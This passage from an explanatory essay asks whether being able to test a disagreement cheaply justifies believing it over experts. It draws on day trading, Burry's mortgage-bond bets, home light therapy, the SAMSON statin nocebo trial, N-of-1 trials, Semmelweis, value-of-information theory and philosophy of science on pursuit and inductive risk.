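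Many of the people who respond to losses had quit before reaching 50 days, so the figures for these veterans are weaker evidence of how a typical beginner would react. Some veterans may also not have been trying to learn. When Taiwan introduced a national lottery, trading on the stock exchange fell by about a quarter, which suggests that many people had been trading for excitement. Barber and colleagues say they can't separate this motive from overconfidence, and a person can easily have both.

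Traders can also lose steadily without quite noticing. Day traders tend to sell their winning shares and hold on to the losing ones, so their completed trades look better than their whole account. Others make a profit before fees and may not count the fees properly. New traders were more likely to join just after a week in which existing day traders had done well. One explanation is that people boast about recent wins and keep quiet about losses, so beginners hear a biased sample of results, much as the recruiter in the previous section sees only the people she hired.

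The mother in Lewis's example could still treat her trade as a cheap experiment if she kept the stake small and capped her losses, because a share she has shorted can rise without limit. But a profit next week would be almost no evidence that she was right to disagree with the market, and it might well encourage her to try again with more money.

### Right too early

The argument from feedback is much weaker in markets where quick results don't bear on the question in dispute. In 2005 Michael Burry, who ran a small hedge fund in California, concluded that many bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) would fail. He couldn't bet against houses by borrowing and selling them, so he bought credit default swaps, which work like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the bond defaults.

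Burry was right, and the swaps eventually made his investors a fortune, but for the first two years they mostly cost money. Some investors wanted to withdraw, and he refused to release the part of their money that was in the swaps. If he had released it, he would probably have had to sell the swaps too early.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the premium is 2% of the sum insured each year and that a dissenter has set aside 6%, enough for three years. She makes many times her stake if the bonds fail in the third year, but if they fail in the fourth, she has run out of money and gets nothing, even though her reasoning was equally good.

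While she waits, she also has to decide how much the lack of a crash should worry her. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the bonds are doomed, and thinks doomed bonds are equally likely to fail in each of the next five years. Two years without a failure have a probability of 0.6 if the bonds are doomed and 1 if they are sound, so her credence should fall to about 0.38. That is still easily high enough to justify a bet that pays many times the stake. But her account shows two years of losses, and an investor who looks only at the account can't tell her from someone who is wrong.

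The professionals on the other side had plenty of quick feedback too. Sellers of this insurance collected their premiums on time, and lenders saw most borrowers keep up their payments while house prices were rising. Every quarter's results seemed to confirm that the business was safe, but they had little bearing on the dispute, which was about what would happen when prices fell across the country. For years, the trades of AIG, a giant insurer that sold large amounts of this insurance, looked much like those of the uncle who tripled his money. In September 2008 the US government had to rescue AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion.

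Doubters also had less power to correct the price than they would have had with Microsoft shares, because swaps on mortgage bonds were new and rarely traded, and the banks that sold them also quoted their value. So the episode doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's narrow claim about the relative prices of large companies' shares. It does show that "the market" is too broad a category for the testability rule, since a dissenter may learn only whether other people have come to agree, even from a price that changes every day.

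Hindsight makes this kind of patience look wiser than it usually is. From the 1990s onwards, many investors bet that Japanese government bond prices would fall, because the government was so deeply in debt. They lost money so regularly that traders called the bet the widowmaker. Prices did fall substantially in the 2020s, but by then most of the people who had predicted it had given up.

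## Experiments and self-treatment: what one person can test

In financial markets, professionals have seen far more results than the outsider who disagrees with them, but in medicine a patient can see more of the relevant results than her doctor. A doctor may have treated a thousand people for back pain, but only the patient feels each morning whether a new mattress has helped.

Doctors usually know only a treatment's average effect. If a painkiller lowers pain by an average of 10 points out of 100 in a trial, everyone may have improved by 10 points, or a third of the patients may have improved by 30 and the rest not at all. According to *N-of-1 Trials as a Decision Support Tool in Clinical Practice*, most clinicians know this limitation well, and know that many of the conditions they treat have no trials. So a patient who finds the painkiller useless isn't necessarily disagreeing with any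 expert. She can also test it herself by stopping the drug, seeing whether the pain changes, and starting again.

Lewis makes an exception to modesty for cases like this. If Adam works best listening to Bach and Beatrice to Beethoven, they won't do better by compromising, because each knows far more than the other about what suits them. He extends the same trust to someone who reports that a diet helped their back pain, though he adds that this may be a placebo effect, an improvement that comes from expecting to improve. He becomes much more sceptical when the person tells everyone else to cut carbohydrates, or concludes that doctors know nothing about back pain. They are then using an uncontrolled test on one person as evidence about other people's backs.

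### Bright rooms and light boxes

Yudkowsky's light bulb experiment does fairly well by this standard, since he claimed little for anyone but his wife. He also had slightly better evidence than a single good winter, because she improved less in the second winter, when she had fewer lights. That is what we would expect if light was the cause, although two winters can differ in many other ways.

His idea was less new than it had seemed when he could find no published study of it. A reader commenting under *Inadequacy and Modesty* warned that anyone who thinks they are the first to try brighter light is quite likely wrong, and added that a cheap treatment nobody can patent may work well without ever reaching a family doctor. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm had built light rooms for hormone experiments, and according to *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related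 Quality of Life*, others later adapted them for treatment.

Patients had to travel to these rooms, stayed for two hours at most, and sat in light much dimmer than a summer's day. Four studies had tried the rooms on seasonal depression with promising results, but nobody had compared them with a light box. Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues moved the treatment into patients' homes and compared it with a light box in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (2021). They took the idea from Yudkowsky's book, and he helped them raise the money.

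Their trial randomly assigned 62 patients to one of two treatments for four weeks. One group hung 40 to 70 very bright LED bulbs in a room at home and spent at least six hours a day there. The other group sat for half an hour each morning with their eyes 20 cm from a standard light box. Patients rated their own symptoms on a depression scale, and their average score at the start was 27 points.

| | Bright room (30 patients) | Light box (32 patients) |
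|---|---|---|
| Light the lamps give off, in lumens | 72,000 to 102,000 | 850 to 1,530 |
| Light reaching the eyes, in lux | about 1,400 to 1,800 on average | 10,000 at the correct distance |
| Hours of treatment a day | 6.75 | 0.6 |
| Improvement after four weeks, in points | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Patients reporting side effects | 8 | 4 |

Both groups improved a lot, and the bright rooms did no better than the light boxes. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points either way, so the rooms could be nearly 3 points better than the boxes or 6 points worse. That fits the claim that about €350 worth of bulbs works roughly as well as a light box, without making anyone sit in front of a lamp. The trial gives less support to the idea that more light works better. Over a whole day, the bright-room patients' eyes received about one and a half to two times as much light as the other group's,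 but these patients did not visibly improve more.

Within the bright-room group, though, patients with more light at eye level improved more. The brighter half improved by 16.7 points on average and the dimmer half by 8.9. Sandkühler and colleagues therefore think a brighter version would probably beat the light box. But they noticed this pattern while exploring the data, and the patients had measured the light themselves with a phone app. Brightness also wasn't assigned at random. It depended on the size of the room and where the patient hung the bulbs, and patients who installed them more carefully may have differed in other ways.

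Every patient received some kind of light, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement was due to light. The researchers rely on earlier studies of light boxes for that, but *Patients' Experience of Winter Depression and Light Room Treatment* describes the evidence for light therapy as unresolved.

The trial also tested a different claim from Yudkowsky's. His wife had already tried a light box without success, and he predicted only that brighter light would be worth trying for others with severe, treatment-resistant seasonal depression. Sandkühler and colleagues recruited people with winter depression in general. A bright room could match the light box on average and still help some of the people for whom the light box fails. Testing that would require a trial on those people.

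### Dandruff and diets

Yudkowsky has treated himself for other complaints too, with mixed results. A dermatologist once diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and gave him a steroid cream, which didn't cure it. Eight years later, the dandruff seemed to get worse while he was trying a ketogenic diet, which is so low in carbohydrate that the body burns fat and produces ketones. He read online that the fungus Candida causes a lot of dandruff and feeds on ketones. He looked up what kills it and found a paper reporting that shampoo with 2% ketoconazole works far better than the 1% version he could buy in the United States. He ordered the stronger one from Thailand, and the dandruff soon stopped bothering him.

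The shampoo worked, but the theory that led him to it was probably wrong. Dermatologists mostly link dandruff to Malassezia, a different yeast that lives on most people's scalps. Ketoconazole kills that too, and doctors have long prescribed it for dandruff. So his test was good evidence that the shampoo worked, but poor evidence about the cause. The result conflicted with one dermatologist's diagnosis, but not with dermatology in general. By then he also knew that the cream had failed, which the dermatologist had not known. Doctors often treat the most likely cause first and rely on patients to come back if that doesn't work.

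His diets went worse. He tried the Shangri-La diet, whose followers take large amounts of flavourless, high-calorie food at set times of day, and it had no effect. In 2014 he spent several weeks researching a ketogenic drink to replace his meals, then months adjusting the recipe. That didn't work either, at least for keeping his weight down permanently. Bathroom scales quickly show whether someone is losing weight, but many people lose weight in the first months of a diet and later regain it, so early success is weak evidence about their weight in three years. Still, he lost only some time and money, and a long shot can be worth trying when the possible loss is that small.

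Yudkowsky concludes that doctors' competence varies widely compared with what he can find out online. He thinks he should not trust a doctor on an important question without checking, and should not trust himself either. When a girlfriend had her first migraine, with a headache and lopsided blobs of colour in her vision, he feared brain damage because he had read a lot about unusual brain injuries and nothing about common complaints.

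### How a quick personal test goes wrong

People usually try a remedy when they feel worst, and this alone can make a useless one look good, because measurements that follow an extreme one tend to be closer to the average. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose a man's back hurts badly in one week out of four, with no pattern. If he buys a copper bracelet at the end of a bad week, the next week has a three-in-four chance of being better with or without it. Even if the bracelet raised that chance to nine in ten, a good week would be only weak evidence that it works, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

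Other complaints end without help. Seasonal depression lifts every spring, so someone who hangs up light bulbs in February will probably feel better by April even if the bulbs do nothing. Yudkowsky avoided mistaking the effect of spring for the effect of the bulbs by comparing whole winters.

People can also feel better because they expect a treatment to help them (the placebo effect), or worse because they expect it to harm them (the nocebo effect). The relief and the aches are real. If a woman only wants to sleep better, it may not matter much to her whether a tablet or her faith in it helped. The cause matters more if the tablet is expensive, if she recommends it to other people, or if the nocebo effect leads her to give up a medicine she needs.

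### Statins, dummy tablets and empty bottles

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking them quit, usually because of side effects such as aching muscles. Yet in trials with more than 80,000 participants, people taking statins had no more symptoms than people taking a placebo. A patient whose legs ache every time she restarts the drug may not find that reassuring, because she has tested it on herself and the trial results are about other people.

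Researchers at Imperial College London ran the SAMSON trial for people in this position and first reported it in 2020. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) gives the full results. All 60 participants had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting, and none planned to try again. Twelve had already tried at least four different drugs or doses.

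Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical-looking placebos, and four were empty. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the trial staff knew which tablets were which. Every day the participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app. They could stop a month's tablets as soon as they felt too ill to continue. Of the participants, 49 completed the year.

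The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. To measure how much of the harm came from taking a tablet of any kind, the researchers calculated what they call the nocebo ratio:

nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) ÷ (statin score − no-tablet score) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0), or about 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms that people had on statins also appeared when they took tablets with no drug in them. The participants were right that the tablets made them feel worse. During the trial, 26 of them stopped at least one statin month early, and 23 stopped at least one placebo month early.

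Quick relief after stopping the pills didn't show that the statin was to blame either, though patients and doctors often take such relief as proof. In the trial, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped taking the statin and 60% of the occasions when they stopped taking the placebo.

Howard and colleagues explain why people who test a statin on themselves tend to blame the drug. These patients stop taking the tablets when their symptoms are at their worst and can only improve, and they restart when they feel well and can only get worse. After a few rounds they have a consistent record that seems to show the drug is at fault. The researchers write that such experiments "replace uncertainty with confident, incorrect conclusions". The patients had fast, easy and repeated feedback, and it made them worse judges of the drug than if they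 had believed the large trials.

The participants later went through their results with a doctor and a nurse. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial. The researchers had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have restarted anyway, though probably few.

The averages don't rule out a real reaction in some people. One participant had extreme symptoms immediately in their second and third statin months, though not in their first, and then withdrew. The researchers had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each person, but some participants felt better on statins than without tablets, which made many of the individual ratios meaningless. SAMSON also tested only one statin at one dose, and excluded people whose symptoms took more than two weeks to appear or who had had dangerous reactions.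 But *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes a larger trial, StatinWISE, that had a similar result. The trial randomised 200 people who had stopped taking statins or were considering stopping, and gave each of them three two-month periods on a statin and three on a placebo. Their muscle symptoms averaged 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the placebo, on a ten-point scale.

Even a perfect test of side effects doesn't measure a drug's benefit. Most SAMSON participants had been prescribed statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, and this group's average risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years was about 24%. If a statin cuts that risk by a quarter, about 6 in every 100 of them avoid the disease because of the drug, but nobody can tell which 6. Someone who stops taking it may feel better within days, but will never find out whether stopping caused a heart attack ten years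 later.

### An N-of-1 trial, step by step

SAMSON was a collection of N-of-1 trials, which are trials on a single patient. (N is the usual symbol for the number of participants.) The patient takes a treatment and a comparison in random order, preferably without knowing which is which. Someone who wants to know whether a sleeping tablet works for him could do it like this:

1. He checks that the question suits the method. The problem has to keep coming back, and the treatment has to act quickly and wear off quickly. If the tablet cured him in the first week, there would be nothing left to compare.
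2. He decides in advance what he will measure, such as the hours he sleeps, and writes it down every morning.
3. A pharmacist fills ten bottles, each with enough tablets for a week, and arranges them in five pairs. One bottle in each pair contains the drug and the other an identical placebo, and a coin toss decides which comes first. Neither he nor his doctor knows the order.
4. He ignores the first few nights of each week, so that the effect of the previous bottle can wear off.
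5. After ten weeks he notes which week in each pair was better, and only then does the pharmacist reveal the order.

If the drug does nothing, each pair is a coin toss, so the chance that all five pairs favour it is 1/2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 32. If the drug works well enough to win nine pairs out of ten, the chance is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. Five wins out of five therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 19, and should raise a credence of 0.2 that the drug works this well to about 0.83.

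This test often misses smaller effects. A drug that wins seven pairs out of ten will win all five only 17% of the time, so a patient who requires five wins will usually reject it. The test can also mislead someone who tries many things, because on average one in 32 useless supplements will win every pair.

The method doesn't suit every treatment, because some, such as a ketogenic diet or sitting under 130 light bulbs, can't be disguised from the patient. Some diseases also change too fast for a long trial. *Evaluating Personalized (N-of-1) Trials in Rare Diseases* describes a possible programme for people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Over 18 two-week periods, each patient would first switch between two drugs for muscle cramps in random order, then stay on the one that seemed better. A longer experiment makes the choice more reliable but leaves the patient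 less time to benefit from it.

The work involved is another obstacle. *Conducting research in individual patients* lists consent forms, matching placebos, printed diaries, statistical analysis and the time to instruct each patient. In Australia, where a national service handled much of this, patients were generally very satisfied and felt they understood their condition better.

People who test treatments on themselves may not end up healthier than people who receive usual care. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) started from the hypothesis that decisions based on these single-patient trials lead to better outcomes than usual care. *The PREEMPT study* set out a test of this for long-lasting muscle and joint pain, in which one group would use a phone app to compare two pain treatments they had chosen with their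 clinicians and the other would receive usual care. The trial included 215 people. After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups, but the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason is that the treatments people chose to compare were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The researchers also looked at the 87 patients who had finished their own trials, received the results and answered questions before and after. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* reports that these patients' treatment preferences did change, but not always in the direction the researchers expected. As in the laboratory studies of base-rate neglect, good feedback did not guarantee that people would draw the right lesson.

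### Convincing other people

Even a well-run N-of-1 trial mostly shows how a treatment affects one person. Others don't know whether their bodies will respond the same way, or how many people tried the remedy without success and never mentioned it. Yudkowsky's experiment gave other people a reason to run a trial, and a result from one household can't do much more than that.

Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, got an unusually clear result by experimenting on himself. In the early 1980s he and the pathologist Robin Warren suspected that a spiral bacterium, now called Helicobacter pylori, caused stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most specialists blamed stress and excess acid, and many doubted that bacteria could live in a healthy stomach. Marshall and Warren had found the bacterium in most of their ulcer patients, but it might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall had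 tried and failed to infect piglets. So in 1984, after an examination showed that his stomach was healthy, he drank a broth of the bacteria. Within about a week he was vomiting, and a biopsy on the tenth day found inflamed tissue with the bacteria in it.

This was strong evidence for a limited claim, that the bacterium could infect and inflame a healthy stomach. Such a stomach rarely becomes inflamed in any given week, and a placebo effect is unlikely to put bacteria in a biopsy. But Marshall did not get an ulcer. If he had waited for one, he would probably have been misled, because only about one infected person in ten ever develops an ulcer. To show that killing the bacterium cured ulcers, researchers had to give antibiotics to many patients and see whose ulcers came back. Marshall had his result in ten days, but an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend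 antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers until 1994.

Ignaz Semmelweis had results from thousands of patients, but they convinced fewer people at the time. He worked at Vienna's general hospital, which had two maternity clinics, one staffed by midwives and the other by doctors and students, who also dissected corpses. In 1846 about 11% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and about 3% in the midwives', mostly of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying something from the corpses on their hands. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining patients. The death rate in their clinic fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June.

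By itself, that fall is weaker evidence than it looks. April had been an exceptionally bad month, like the bout of back pain that sends a man out to buy a bracelet, and deaths had also been about 2% in February, before anyone washed in chlorine. The figures for 1848 are much stronger evidence, because about 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic that year, after a gap that had lasted for years.

The hospital still did not renew his post in 1849, and most leading obstetricians rejected his theory for the rest of his life. This was partly his own fault, because he published no full account until 1861 and insisted that every case of childbed fever had the same kind of cause, which his critics had good reason to doubt. He also could not explain what the doctors carried on their hands, and his theory implied that they had killed their own patients. But any hospital could test the washing without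 accepting the theory, and needed only a basin and some chlorinated lime. Gustav Michaelis, an obstetrician in Kiel, did so and soon reported success, but few other obstetricians thought the idea plausible enough to try it properly.

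## Being right versus being able to afford a mistake

An obstetrician could have taught his students that Semmelweis was almost certainly wrong and still had good reason to try handwashing with chlorinated lime. Suppose his clinic had 3,000 births a year, 11% of the mothers died, and he saw a 5% chance that handwashing would cut this to 3%. If it did, it would save 240 women a year. Even at a 5% chance, he should have expected it to save an average of 12 women a year, in return for sore hands and the price of the lime.

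That is the cost reading of the testability rule, and it justifies using the basins. The warrant reading gives him no reason to trust his own judgment over the experts' until he has compared a few months of deaths.

### A spray with a 5% chance of working

The same point holds for much smaller stakes. A woman with hay fever hears from a neighbour about a herbal spray. Her doctor says such sprays don't work. She has no special knowledge of it, so she defers to the doctor and puts the chance that it works at 5%. A month's trial would take 2 units of money and bother, and a spray that worked would be worth 100 units to her. If it works, she has an 80% chance of noticing an improvement. If it doesn't, she still has a 20% chance of seeming to improve, because the pollen eases off or she expects to feel better. She plans to keep using the spray if she improves and throw it away if she doesn't.

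Suppose for now that it costs her nothing to go on using a useless spray. Then she gains only if the spray works and the trial shows it:

value of trying = 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 − 2 = +2

So she should try it. To see what she should believe afterwards, imagine 1,000 people in her position, each with a different doubtful remedy.

| | Seems to help | Seems not to help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy works | 40 | 10 | 50 |
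| Remedy doesn't work | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 people who improve, only 40 (about 17%) have a remedy that works. If the woman improves, she should keep using the spray while believing that it is probably useless, and her doctor can agree with her on both points.

The less the trial costs, the lower her credence can be for trying to still make sense. She breaks even at a credence of 2.5% when the trial costs 2, and would break even at 0.25% if it cost 0.2.

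Being able to test the spray doesn't make it more likely to work. She has a 23% chance of ending up with a credence of 17.4% and a 77% chance of ending up at 1.3%. Her average credence afterwards is therefore 0.23 × 17.4% + 0.77 × 1.3% = 5%, the same as before the trial. If being able to run the test justified a higher credence today, she would have to expect the test to lower it on average. An easy test gives a dissenter a reason to run it, but no reason to be more confident beforehand.

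### What the result is worth

The value of information is how much a test can be expected to improve a decision. If information is free, getting it before a decision never makes the decision worse in expectation, and often makes it better. For example, checking the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella is worthwhile if it doesn't take too long. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces this result to Janina Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher who published it in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also worked it out in notes he never published, and most philosophers now cite a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned the idea into a method for business decisions, in which a manager estimates what a sample or survey would be worth and buys it only if it costs less than that.

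Their method shows that the woman in the hay fever example would do better to ignore the result. She gains 2 on average if she obeys it, but would gain 0.05 × 100 − 2, or 3, if she used the spray regardless. She loses nothing by continuing with a useless spray, so the result can only do harm, by persuading her to throw away one that works. According to the lecture notes *Value-of-Information*, information has no value to someone who won't change their decision. The +2 comes entirely from using the spray, not from learning anything.

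The test becomes useful once carrying on has a price. Suppose that using the spray for good costs 6:

- If she skips the trial and simply adopts the spray, she can expect 0.05 × 100 − 6 = −1.
- If she tries it for a month and carries on only if she improves, she can expect 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.23 × 6 − 2 = +0.62.

Without a trial, she should not use the spray, and that choice is worth 0. The month's result is therefore worth 2.62 to her, and she pays 2 for it. A perfect test would be worth 4.7, so she should not pay more than that for any test of this spray.

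Pettigrew also describes an epistemic version of the theorem, which Graham Oddie proved in 1997. Gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy that people can expect their own credences to have, and it very often raises it. So the woman has some reason to run a test even if no decision depends on it. This is the closest that the mere availability of a test comes to supporting the warrant reading, but it only gives her reason to expect a more accurate belief after she runs the test.

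The theorem shows only that she should expect the test to help, judging by her own estimate of how it works, and that estimate can be wrong. If she thinks useless sprays seem to help only 2% of the time, an improvement will raise her credence to 68% when it should be 17%. The patients who blamed their statins made this kind of mistake, since they didn't know how often a dummy tablet would make them ache.

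Some people also have reasons to refuse free information. For example, someone might rather not know whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease. The philosopher Wheeler argues that such cases only look like exceptions, because the information isn't really free. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find a deeper problem for people with imprecise credences. Someone who can say only that the spray's chance of working is "somewhere between 1% and 10%" doesn't have Good's guarantee, on the plausible theories of how such a person should decide.

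### Pursuing an idea and accepting it

Scientists often work for years on ideas they don't believe. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, or working on it. Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* gives the example of the many nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but were reluctant or unwilling to accept it. One of them, Edward Frankland, didn't want people to take him for a blind believer. Laudan's distinction explains how it could be rational to work on the atomic theory, or on Copernicus's astronomy, when there were still strong reasons to accept a rival.

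In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce advised that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quick one should go first, even if it looks a good deal less likely. Suppose the quick hypotheses each have a 5% chance of being true and take three days to test, while the slow one has a 20% chance and takes thirty. In that time, a scientist can test either ten quick hypotheses, with a 40% chance that at least one is true, or the slow one, with a 20% chance.

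Peirce thought that scientists had far too many hypotheses and too little time and money to test them all, so they should choose which to test on grounds of economy. If a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would reply that he didn't have time to make gold. Choosing a hypothesis to test, which he called abduction, "commits us to nothing" and only puts the hypothesis on the list of cases to try.

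Peirce would therefore accept the testability rule as advice about what to try, but not as a reason for belief. A test also has to be informative. According to *In Pursuit of Resistance*, he mainly advised gathering evidence by looking for consequences that nobody would have expected if the hypothesis were false. The philosopher of science Fischer similarly divides the virtues that make an experiment worth doing into those that increase what scientists can learn from it, such as a clear signal, and those that reduce the resources it requires.

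Nyrup, in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, calculates the expected value of pursuing a hypothesis by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The outcomes are accepting a truth, accepting a falsehood, rejecting a truth and rejecting a falsehood. Because the hypothesis's own probability is only one factor, a much less likely hypothesis can be the better one to pursue if it would be more interesting to know about or easier to settle. For simplicity, Nyrup leaves out the cost of testing. Duerr and Fischer (2025) include it in *Rationally warranted promise*, and compare the choice to a health service deciding which treatments to fund. They also note that a project can be worth pursuing because either result would teach a lot. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider expected to learn something important whether or not they found the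 Higgs boson.

Physicists had assumed that the laws of nature make no distinction between a process and its mirror image, a principle called conservation of parity. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that the principle might break down in the weak interactions, which govern some kinds of radioactive decay, because this would explain a puzzle about certain particles. They suggested experiments to test the idea. Nyrup, citing the historian Allan Franklin, reports that many of the physicists involved were quite convinced that the experiments would refute it. Richard Feynman bet a colleague $50 to $1 that they would. Lee and Yang were right, and Feynman paid. The sceptics' decision to run the experiments was sound even though they had predicted the wrong result.

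Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, shows that it can be rational to act on a thesis without believing it. In one of Plato's dialogues, Meno argues that it is useless to inquire into what you don't know. Socrates admits that he isn't sure of his answer, but insists that people will be better and braver if they inquire. Jeffrey, for amusement, sets the value of gaining knowledge at 1,000 and the loss from wasted effort at 1, which makes inquiry rational even if it has only one chance in a thousand of succeeding. He says that faith in this sense is a commitment to a line of action and doesn't require believing the thesis.

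Lewis gives dissenters much the same advice. He thinks that people known for being right against the experts resemble venture capitalists, who back many companies and profit from a few. These dissenters' bold guesses are right more often than chance would suggest, but are still usually wrong. He thinks they should investigate a hunch in case it proves right, and believe the consensus until then. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that they should defer in the meantime, as his confidence about the Bank of Japan showed. In *Blind Empiricism* (2017), the chapter of his book that defends having theories, he wants tests to correct beliefs that people already hold on the strength of the arguments, whereas Lewis wants people to test a hunch before they believe it.

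### How sure one has to be

Some philosophers think the cost of a mistake does affect more than action. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough.
4. How much is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
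5. So scientists have to make value judgments as part of their job.

We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but less sure that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. If Rudner is right, we need less evidence to accept a claim when a mistake would do little harm.

The usual 5% level of statistical significance is the error rate among treatments that do nothing, though Rudner takes it to mean that a scientist will be wrong once in twenty times. If researchers tested the 1,000 doubtful remedies at this level, they would accept about 48 of the 960 useless ones along with the 40 that work, so more than half of the remedies they accepted would be useless. The woman with hay fever used a looser test, and her credence is only 17%. However minor the consequences of a mistake would be for her, it is strange to say that she accepts a claim she thinks is probably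 false.

Jeffrey rejects Rudner's first step. He thinks a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities and leave decisions to whoever has to act. We can't tell how bad a mistake about a hypothesis would be until we know what somebody will do with it. The hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be probable enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. Similarly, a credence of 17% is high enough for the woman to go on using the spray, but not for her to give up a medicine that works or to sell the spray to her neighbours.

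Rudner anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 17% has still accepted a hypothesis, that it is 17%. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it, just as being thirsty is different from accepting that one is thirsty.

Douglas (2000) raises a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and Douglas points out that scientists take such risks long before they announce a result. She discusses studies that tested whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of significance produces fewer false alarms, which lead to needless regulation, but misses more real harms, which leaves the public exposed. Only a better or larger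 experiment can reduce both errors. Scientists also have to classify doubtful data, and policymakers never see most of these choices, so they can't weigh the risks themselves.

Douglas thinks values affect how much evidence to demand but have no direct place in the argument for what is true, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no evidence that it is. Rudner and Douglas would therefore accept an in-between version of the testability rule, in which low stakes can make it reasonable to accept a claim sooner without making it more probable.

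Other philosophers have made a similar claim about knowledge, known as pragmatic encroachment. In an example that Jason Stanley uses, Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday, sees long queues, and considers coming back on Saturday to deposit her money. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on the deposit, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If she has a large bill due and almost nothing in her account, she seems not to know it, although she remembers the same thing. Stanley concludes that what people know depends partly on their stakes. In 2002, Fantl and McGrath defended a related principle, that if you know something, any remaining doubt must make no difference to what you should do.

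Critics find it implausible that two people with the same evidence could differ in what they know because one of them has a bill to pay. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) explains the evidentialist reply that what we should believe depends only on our evidence. On this view, wanting something to be true can be a practical reason to believe it, but it can never justify the belief.

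Even if Fantl and McGrath are right, a dissenter gains little. When the woman loses nothing by carrying on with the spray, she should carry on whether her credence that it works is 17% or 100%, so her doubt doesn't affect what she should do. But their principle gives only a necessary condition for knowledge. Low stakes can remove one obstacle to knowing that the spray works, but she would still need the evidence.

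### Willingness to be tested

A defender of the warrant reading might reply that people who offer to be tested are more reliable than people who don't. Someone who expects to fail will avoid the test, so an offer to take it is evidence of reliability even before the result comes in.

Someone's willingness to test a claim is evidence that the claim is correct, but the effect is usually small. Suppose 90% of people with a correct claim would agree to a test, and 60% of people with a mistaken one. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability that the claim is correct from 5% to about 7%. Refusal is more informative. Only 10% of people with a correct claim would refuse, against 40% of the others, so a refusal lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.3%.

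Willingness to be tested is weak evidence that someone is right, because most people who are wrong sincerely think they are right. Feynman was willing to be tested at 50 to 1, and the day traders who kept losing were tested every day. Agreeing to a low-risk test is even weaker evidence, since someone with serious doubts can do it too. Marshall was unlikely to drink a broth of bacteria on a whim, so his willingness to do it showed that he was sincere. Low risk makes it easier to justify testing your own judgment, but it also makes your willingness to take the test weaker evidence that you are right.

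A record of past tests is much better evidence. In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky says that when people wrote code to test ideas about AI, he asked to see it before he saw the results. He wanted to test his judgment by predicting the outcome, and to have the prediction on record so that neither side could reinterpret it later. If he had correctly predicted ten results that surprised other people, that would be a reason to take his eleventh prediction seriously.

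The same chapter describes a test that was cheap but taught almost nothing. A startup founder wanted to give users a primitive version of his product as soon as possible to see whether they liked it. Yudkowsky predicted that they wouldn't, because it wasn't yet the best tool for anything they did. It failed, and the founder was discouraged. If a crude version attracts users 5% of the time when the idea is good and 1% of the time when it is bad, failure is 95% likely for a good idea and 99% likely for a bad one, so it should barely have changed the founder's mind. A commenter on the chapter defends early releases because they show which faults users notice and which they don't care about. That is a sensible reason to release early, though learning this is different from learning whether the product is any good.

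### Costs that a quick trial leaves out

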